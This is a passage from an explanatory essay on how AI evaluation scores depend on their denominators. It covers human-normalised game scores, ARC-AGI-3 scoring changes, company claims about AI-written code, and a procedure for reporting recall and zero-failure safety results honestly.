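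### Which human, and on what scale

The usual formula also allows for the points that a player would get by pressing buttons at random:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random).

A human-normalized score sets random play at 0% and the chosen human at 100%. Suppose random play earns 100 points in a game and an AI agent earns 1,000. Compared with a tester who earns 1,100 points, the agent scores 900/1,000, or 90%. Compared with a record of 9,100 points, it scores 900/9,000, or 10%. If someone then raises the record to 18,100, the agent's score drops to 5%, although it plays as before.

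This change of reference happened in research on Atari games. In 2015, DeepMind compared its game-playing agent with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and the agent 401.2, which gave the agent a human-normalised score of 1,327%. In 2019, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde proposed using human world records instead, and questioned earlier claims that agents played better than people. Measured against the Breakout record of 864, the same agent scores 46%.

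Within one game, changing the reference multiplies every agent's normalized score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the ranking by average score across several games can change. Suppose random play scores 0 in two games and a tester scores 100 in both, but the records are 1,000 and 200. Agent A scores 300 and 50, while agent B scores 100 and 120. Measured against the tester, A has the higher average, 175% to 110%, but measured against the records, B does, 35% to 27.5%.

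| Agent and reference | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, compared with the tester | 300% | 50% | 175% |
| B, compared with the tester | 100% | 120% | 110% |
| A, compared with the records | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| B, compared with the records | 10% | 60% | 35% |

A leads when the tester is the reference because its 300% in the first game dominates the average. Using the record instead nearly erases A's advantage in that game because the record is so high.

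Some benchmarks don't subtract the random score. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about software that helps models play games, follows the rules of the AI GameStore benchmark and divides each raw score by the median human's score. By this method, the agent in the example above, with 1,000 points against the tester's 1,100, would score 91% instead of 90%, and random play would score 9%.

The choice of scale can matter even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which its Claude models rewrite a program to run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. If the unmodified program counts as 0% and the researcher's result as 100%, Mythos Preview scores (52 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 1,700%. If the evaluator instead measures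 the running time saved, which is 98% for Mythos Preview and 75% for the researcher, Mythos Preview scores 131%. Opus 4 scores 67% on the first scale and 89% on the second. Anthropic advises readers not to rely on the absolute multiple, because it depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

A score measured against human work also depends on which moments of that work the evaluator selects. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude models suggested the next step in a research session, and a separate Claude model judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time at 129 moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher had taken a detour. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models won about 20% of the time. Anthropic says the 64% is not a direct comparison with human judgment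 and uses the test mainly to compare models with one another.

### How ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, compares how efficiently models and people learn unfamiliar games. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, each with several levels and no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. Each move counts as an action, but reasoning between moves does not.

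For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human's actions ÷ model's actions)².

If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, they would score 50% and 10%. An unfinished level scores zero, and no level can score more than 115%. (The paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%. *VISTA*, which used the official scoring program, also applies the limit after squaring.)

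Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first four gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average over all games.

A total score of 25% can therefore describe very different models. One might have finished every level with twice as many actions as the human. Another might have matched the human in a quarter of the games and failed the first level of all the others.

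To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the median human. A level completed just before that cutoff scores about 4%, so the 1% in the example above shouldn't occur on the official leaderboard. According to the paper, stopping early makes a negligible difference because such inefficient play earns so little. That holds for the level itself, but a stopped model also loses its chance at the later levels, which are worth more.

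The human reference comes from members of the public who played each game once, in person, without having seen it before. About ten people tried a typical game. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who completed it, by number of actions, and takes the upper median, which is third place if four or five people completed the level.

ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and its table adds up to 145 attempts that solved the whole game, or 42%. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. In the game called bp35, only 2 of 14 players finished, so the reference for the last level is the slower of those two. The other 12 would score below 100% under the rules for models, however efficiently they played the levels they completed. A score of 100%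 therefore represents a typical person among those who succeeded, and that person may be much better at the game than a typical person overall.

### The April 2026 revision

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The April revision of the paper instead ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first among the launch models with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini with 0.40%.

ARC Prize Foundation changed two scoring rules. It moved the human reference on each level from the second-best player to the median player, and it raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. The foundation explains that the second-best result sometimes reflected luck. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the lowest number of actions unreachable. The foundation raised the limit because a player could beat the reference by a wide margin on every level but one and still finish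 below 100%.

The new reference is the most likely reason for the higher scores, though the published figures don't prove it. A human who takes more actions raises every model's score, and squaring magnifies the effect. If the new reference player takes 16% more actions than the old one, scores rise by 35%, which is the increase from 0.37% to 0.50%. The higher limit helps only when a model beats the human on one level and does worse than the human on another level it completes in the same game. Models that scored below 1% overall had little to gain from the higher limit.

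Changing the reference can also change how models rank. Suppose the second-best player needed 10 actions on each of two levels, while the median player needed 11 on the first and 20 on the second. Switching the reference from the second-best player to the median player would multiply scores by 1.21 on the first level and by 4 on the second. A model that had completed the second level would therefore gain much more than one that had completed only the first.

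Rounding could also have contributed. All four launch scores in the revised paper end in a zero, which suggests that ARC Prize Foundation rounded them to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, so Gemini's 0.40% may be the old 0.37% rounded up. Opus 4.6 had at most 0.37% before, so rounding can't account for all of its rise. The foundation could also have run the models again or altered some games. Its list of changes includes new versions of 15 games alongside the new scoring rules, but all 15 are public games, and the official leaderboard uses private ones.

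The foundation puts the net effect of the two rule changes at half a percentage point for both humans and AI. That figure doesn't match the launch scores, since the top score rose by 0.13 points and Gemini's by 0.03. Scoring the stored March runs once with only the new reference and once with only the new limit would separate the two effects.

The meaning of 100% changed as well. The foundation describes it as matching or beating the median human on every level, but the higher limit lets a model make up for a score below 100% on one level with a score above 100% on another. In a five-level game, a model that scores 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the last and hardest level to reach 100% overall, so it could take about 20% more actions than the human on that level.

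### Shares of a company's work

AI companies also report what share of their own work AI does. The denominator is then "all the code" or "all the research", neither of which has one natural unit. Suppose that a small team has the following week:

| Work | Done by | Tasks | Hours a person would need | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fixes | AI | 6 | 6 | 300 |
| Writing automatic tests | AI | 1 | 4 | 1,500 |
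| Designing experiments | People | 3 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | | 10 | 40 | 2,000 |

Four companies with identical teams could publish four different percentages, depending on what they measured. In each team, AI did 70% of the tasks, 25% of the work in hours and 90% of the lines. If people spent two hours supervising the AI and 30 hours on the experiments, 6% of their time (2 of 32 hours) went on the work that AI did.

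Even "hours" can mean either the time people would have needed to do the work or the time they actually spent, and the two can differ greatly. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that would have taken a person four years, by the estimate of the engineer who supervised it. Four years is 48 months of work, so if a team of 48 people did nothing else with AI that month, Claude would account for half of the team's output measured by the time people would have needed, but a far smaller share measured by the time people spent. Anthropic also says that some of the work Claude does would not otherwise have happened, so AI can add to the total as well as take over part of it.

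Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. "New code" could be measured in characters, lines or whole changes. For an earlier figure, in 2024, Google's researchers divided the number of characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed. The 75% may have been calculated differently, especially if it includes code from agents that write entire files without anyone accepting individual suggestions.

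Anthropic's figure for May 2026, more than 80%, is the share of lines of code merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. Each line counts equally, whether it holds a difficult algorithm or a routine setting. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate also includes scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated. If Claude wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines, people wrote 100 and other software generated 100, Claude's share would be 80% of all the lines but 89% of those written by Claude or people.

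A high share can also come from a larger total. According to Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If at most 20% of that code was not attributed to Claude, the unattributed code could still be up to 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Claude's share could therefore have risen to 80% without people writing any less code, although the unattributed code also includes automatically generated code and lines by Claude that the tracking missed.

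In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research guesses that AI has made engineers less than twice as productive, rather than the ten times that a 90% share of code might suggest. Its reason is that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value, which raises AI's share much more than it raises useful output. Anthropic agrees that eightfold growth in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

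Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of all AI research and development at the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic placed 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3.

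The 26% is the share of work that reaches the AL4 threshold, which differs from the share that AI does. For example, if Claude did 80% of the work at AL4, 40% of the work at AL3 and nothing else, it would do about 46% of the total. The threshold can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of all the work up to AL4.

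Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Ratings that overstate AI's contribution would raise the share, as would records that describe some kinds of work in more detail than others.

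Converting the ratings into a percentage of "work" also requires weights. Mint describes the records and the scale but gives no rule for how much each piece of work counts. The 26% is a share of tasks if a month-long project counts the same as an afternoon's repair, or a share of hours if each counts in proportion to the time it took. These shares can differ as widely as in the small team above.

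Outsiders have limited means of checking these scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the related question of how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

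Google's 75% refers to new code that engineers approved, while Anthropic's 80% refers to lines in production that it could trace to Claude. Either number could change if the company adopted the other's rule, so the two percentages don't show which company has automated more. The 26% doesn't contradict the 80%, because Claude can write most of the lines while people still direct most of the research. Each company can compare its own figures over time if it keeps the same rule, but it would also have to publish the totals to show whether AI had replaced human work or added to it.

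## How to report a score with a proxy denominator

An evaluator who can't find the true denominator can still publish a score that readers can interpret. The procedure below has six steps, and each prevents a particular error.

1. State the claim, its target population and the unit of count. Otherwise, readers may apply a score for listed flaws to all flaws, or a rate per message to users.
2. Give the raw numerator. "85%" could mean 17 of 20 or 1,700 of 2,000, and without the count nobody can recalculate the score with another denominator.
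3. Name the proxy denominator, the rule that produced it and the date of that rule. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the results can pick the one with the best score.
4. Publish the count at every stage, from the cases scheduled to the cases scored. This exposes denominator inflation and other silent losses.
5. Give bounds, or the score under a second defensible denominator, so that readers can tell how much the result depends on the choice.
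6. State which comparisons hold. Otherwise, readers will rank systems that faced different totals.

### Rewriting "finds 85% of vulnerabilities"

Suppose a company announces that its model "finds 85% of vulnerabilities". Its records contain these counts:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| On a public list for 12 open-source programs | 50 |
| Reproduced by the evaluator before the test | 46 |
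| In programs that the model finished scanning | 40 |
| Found by the model | 34 |

The company divided 34 by 40. It was reasonable to leave out the four vulnerabilities that nobody could reproduce, because the evaluator excluded them before the test for a reason unrelated to the model. The company left out the other six because the model's scan crashed. A customer would not have learned about those six, so they belong in the denominator, and the score is 34/46, or 74%.

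The model also issued 86 warnings that matched nothing on the list. Reviewers confirmed 11 of them as real vulnerabilities and rejected 75. The programs therefore contain at least 46 + 11 = 57 vulnerabilities, of which the model found 45. Its recall for everything in the programs is at most 45/57, or 79%, so the claim of 85% can't be true of all vulnerabilities. A full version of the claim would be:

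> The model found 34 of 46 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 12 open-source programs (74%). The list has 50 vulnerabilities, of which the evaluator could reproduce 46. The scan crashed on programs containing 6 of those 46, which count as missed under a rule chosen before the test. Leaving those 6 out gives 34 of 40 (85%). The model issued 120 warnings, and reviewers confirmed 45, including 11 vulnerabilities missing from the list. The total number of vulnerabilities is unknown but is at least 57, so the model found at most 79% of them. Another tool's results are comparable if it scans the same versions of these programs and the same reviewers check its warnings.

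If the company wants the 74% to apply to other programs, it also needs to report a confidence interval. Treating the 46 vulnerabilities as an independent random sample gives an interval of about 60% to 84%. The interval should probably be wider, because flaws in the same program tend to resemble one another.

The company should also compare its finds with the list for each type of flaw, because a list can look long enough overall and still be too short for one type. In the graphics card search in *Forage V2*, the agents found 25 real models in a product series estimated to have 15, and 15 in another estimated to have 9. Planting flaws would give the company a known total, but only for the planted ones.

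### Which cases stay in the denominator

Stage-by-stage counts are especially useful when the system under test affects what can be scored. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, for example, examines a simulated decision-making system with 24 parts, each under three levels of demand, for a total of 72 units. The researchers could score a unit only if the system had used that part often enough to leave evidence. Their rule, fixed in advance, admitted 55 units, and a second check left 54. The paper treats the 18 exclusions as results because they mark where the test provides no evidence.

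The paper recommends reporting performance both on the cases with enough evidence and on all scheduled cases. If an evaluator judged 50 of the 54 units correctly, these scores would be 93% and 69%. The paper also warns that exclusions may concentrate in rarely used parts of a system, so the evaluation might never test for failures that affect few people. An evaluator can check for this by breaking the exclusions down by user group or type of task.

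A failure at one step often prevents later checks from running. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on structural engineering tasks, such as modelling a steel frame and calculating how it responds to a load. It divided by the same 1,350 outcomes at every stage and counted a required check that couldn't run as a failure. With only generic engineering guidance, the agents produced a usable model file in 87.0% of outcomes, a model that matched the reference in 25.0%, and a fully successful result in 22.0%. Dividing the successes by only the outcomes with a matching model would have given a final score of about 88%.

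Several other evaluations keep failed cases in the denominator:

- *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of agents that work with patient charts, gives a score of zero to every episode without a valid submission.
- In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a test of AI code review, one system returned nothing in 7 of its 24 runs. Those runs stayed in the denominator under a rule that the researchers had registered beforehand.
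- Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, a study of permission checks for AI agents, keeps errors in the denominator without counting them as correct refusals. A check that crashes hasn't recognised a bad request, even if the request doesn't go through.

A check that doesn't apply to a case should be excluded from the denominator, but whether it applies has to depend on the task, not the result. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) used a list of applicable criteria drawn up in advance for each patient. It calls the failure rate "non-estimable" for any group of patients with no applicable criteria. *APTInvestBench* (2026), which tests agents that investigate cyberattacks, scores an empty report as zero if there was evidence to find and as "N/A" if there was none, because 0/0 has no value.

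### Denominators selected by the outcome

Some denominators include only cases where the outcome of interest occurred. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026), a search analytics preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes 17,206 stored AI answers that cited part of a telecoms company's website. Only 9 of those answers also cited one rival company, and 240 cited another. Because the set contains only answers that cite the first company, these low counts don't show that AI answers rarely cite the rivals, which could appear in thousands of other answers.

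Pagadala labels such figures as coming from a set selected by the outcome, and withdraws the comparisons that depended on them. The remedy is to set the list of questions before launch and count every company's citations across all the answers.

A milder version occurs when a system's output determines its own denominator. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) shows this by reporting the unit and denominator for each outcome. Readers in the study looked for evidence about whether genetic variants cause disease. Recall is always out of 176 reference criteria, but the accuracy of the strength ratings is out of the number of criteria the readers recalled in each condition.

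Suppose readers using tool A recall 100 of the 176 criteria and rate the strength of 90 correctly, while readers using tool B recall 160 and rate 136 correctly. Out of the criteria recalled, A scores 90% and B scores 85%, although B led to 46 more correct ratings. Out of all 176, A scores 51% and B scores 77%. A's 90% is valid for the criteria that its readers recalled, but it doesn't show that A is the better tool.

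### Zero results in developers' reports

A reported zero needs a denominator as much as any other score does. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) includes an October 2026 audit that selected one claim from each of eight AI developers, where possible. The audit covered documents published between January 2025 and August 2026 and gave priority to the earliest document with both a count and a zero or near-zero result.

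| Developer and model | Reported result | What the developer counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at a single task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering tasks, with 30 attempts at each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% self-harm defect rate | Not given |
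| Amazon, xAI and Meta | Verbal conclusions, such as "below professional capability" | Not given |
| Mistral AI | No qualifying document in 50 news posts | – |

Microsoft reports 0% without giving the number of cases or the exact number of defects. As Singh points out, a 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't show that no events occurred. If a developer rounds to the nearest whole percent, 49 harmful replies in 10,000 become 0%.

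The developers that gave counts used different units, so their zeros aren't comparable either. If OpenAI's ten attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate for that task is 26%. Anthropic's limit depends on whether tasks or attempts are counted. If the four tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the upper limit is 53% of such tasks solved within 30 attempts. If the model's 120 failed attempts at these four tasks were independent, the upper limit on its average success rate per attempt is 2.5%. Singh warns against treating counts of this kind as independent trials, so both limits are rough.

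The audit doesn't show how common bare zeros are, because it selected one claim per developer and looked specifically for zeros. A developer whose selected claim lacks a denominator may have published one elsewhere.

Repeating similar cases can make an error rate of zero look better supported than it is. In Wang's study, the permission check wrongly allowed none of 1,360 bad requests, and the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.28%. But the 1,360 requests came from only 68 written scenarios, each adapted to four settings and run five times. With 68 as the denominator, the same formula gives an upper limit of 5.3%. Wang acknowledges that the repeats add no independently designed cases and that the interval isn't a security guarantee.

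*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* uses the more cautious unit for its main result. The researchers found no false detections in 54 units, which would give an upper limit of 5.4% on the false detection rate. But those units came from only 20 separate parts of the system, so the paper reports 0 of 20 and an upper limit of 13.9%, still below the 20% maximum the researchers had set in advance.

Some tests can't produce a meaningful zero. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, considers a check that uses successful appeals to find wrong decisions. The check can find errors only in decisions that users can appeal, so if they can appeal only 1% of removals, it can't show an error rate above 1%, however many removals were wrong. The paper therefore separates "no finding" from "uninformative" and recommends that evaluators set the boundary between them before extracting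 the data.

### Rewriting "no harmful outputs"

Suppose a developer reports that a test of its chatbot produced "no harmful outputs". A full version might be:

> The evaluator sent 1,200 harmful requests in English, once each, to version 4.2 of the chatbot with its safety filters on. Fifty requests timed out. A grading program checked the other 1,150 replies and flagged none as harmful. In an earlier check against human judgments, the program recognised 80% of harmful replies. If that figure holds here and the requests are independent, the rate of harmful replies to similar requests is below 0.33%, with 95% confidence. If all 50 missing replies would have been harmful, the rate for the 1,200 requests would be at least 4.2%. The test did not cover repeated attempts, other languages or ordinary use.

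The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,150, or 0.26%, on the rate of flagged replies. Dividing this by the program's 80% recall gives 0.33%. The missing replies add far more uncertainty, so rerunning the 50 requests would be a better use of the evaluator's time than adding a few hundred new ones.

To claim a rate below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent prompts with no failures, even with a perfect grading program. None of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed is that large. For a rate below 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Kaur adds that publishing the upper limit takes no extra work, because the developer already has the numbers.

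The version number and the filters belong in the claim because a clean result for one version may not apply to the next. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that developers can change a model's weights, instructions, filters or tools without changing the product's name.

### What existing guidance covers

Official and community guidance covers parts of this procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. An evaluator who does the same has to state the target population, but the distinction doesn't help with recall.

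STREAM, a 2025 community standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports, asks for the number of test items and the uncertainty of the results. A developer could report both for a set of 300 questions without knowing what share of all dangerous tasks those questions represent. These requirements don't settle which proxy to use or what bounds to publish when the total is unknown.

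### What each kind of missing denominator allows

An evaluator can prevent misreadings by publishing both the claims a number supports and the claims it doesn't. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) does this for an audit of 56,198 web pages. The audit produced 35,998 records of passages that might need review. This count indicates how much work reviewers face, but it isn't an error count, because nobody had confirmed that the passages were wrong. An AI model also flagged 100 of 300 sampled low-priority pages, but the sample favoured risky pages, so the 33% rate doesn't apply to low-priority pages in general.

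The same format works for each kind of missing denominator:

| What is missing | What an evaluator may claim | What the data don't support |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for some test items | Bounds for the whole test | A ranking of systems whose bounds overlap |
| A list of all possible prompts or replies | A rate, or an upper limit, for prompts like those tested | A rate of zero, or a rate for different users |
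| The number of items to be found | The number found, precision, an upper bound on recall, and a ratio to another system that searched the same material | The share of all items found, or the number that remain |
| The number of kinds not yet seen | An estimated minimum, and the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind | A maximum |
| The amount of use | The number of reports, and bounds on the change in the harm rate if use and reporting are roughly known | A harm rate, or a ranking of systems by safety |
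| The best possible result | Performance relative to a named person, group or record | Closeness to perfection |
| The total amount of work | A share by a stated measure, such as lines or hours, and its trend under a fixed rule | A comparison with a company that uses another measure |

The claims about kinds also require independent trials and a consistent way of grouping results. Evaluators who compare rates across studies also need matching units, as the audits of medical scribes showed.

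### Several denominators and selective quotation

Publishing several denominators gives a company more numbers to choose from. The company in the vulnerability example could put 85% in a headline and 74% in an appendix, and both would be accurate.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) shows how far such figures can spread. Two people labelled items from an AI agent's memory according to whether the evidence supported them, and 631 items remained after exclusions. The share labelled "contradicted" could be any of the following:

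| What the figure counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Items that both people labelled "contradicted" | 3/631 | 0.48% |
| Items with that label after they resolved disagreements | 4/631 | 0.63% |
| Individual judgments | 9/1,266 | 0.71% |
| Items that either person labelled "contradicted" | 6/631 | 0.95% |

The highest figure is twice the lowest. The paper describes these as four denominators, but three of them are the same and only the numerators differ. The paper limits the choice between figures by giving them different purposes. Any statement about how common contradictions are has to use the 4 of 631.

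Evaluators can name the main denominator before the test and label the others as secondary. If the company had registered the 46 reproduced vulnerabilities as its main denominator, anyone could have seen that a headline score of 85% departed from the plan. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends registering test plans in advance and preserving null results, partly because developers may, in their reports, emphasise the defences they evaluated and omit attacks they didn't run.

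Registration helps only if outsiders can read the plan and verify its date. Even then, a company that already knows its scans often crash could register "completed scans" as its main denominator and publish the 85% without departing from its plan. Readers can catch this only if the company also publishes the count at every stage.

If the plan turns out to be wrong, for example because the search finds more items than the list contains, the evaluator should publish both the planned and revised scores and explain the change.

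Putting the main score and its closest alternative in one sentence is better than withholding the other denominators. For example, the company could write "34 of 46 listed vulnerabilities (74%), or 34 of 40 (85%) in completed scans". Someone can still quote only half of that sentence, but readers who find the original can see what they left out. Withholding the other denominators wouldn't prevent selective quotation, because the company would still choose which number to publish, and nobody else could calculate the alternatives.
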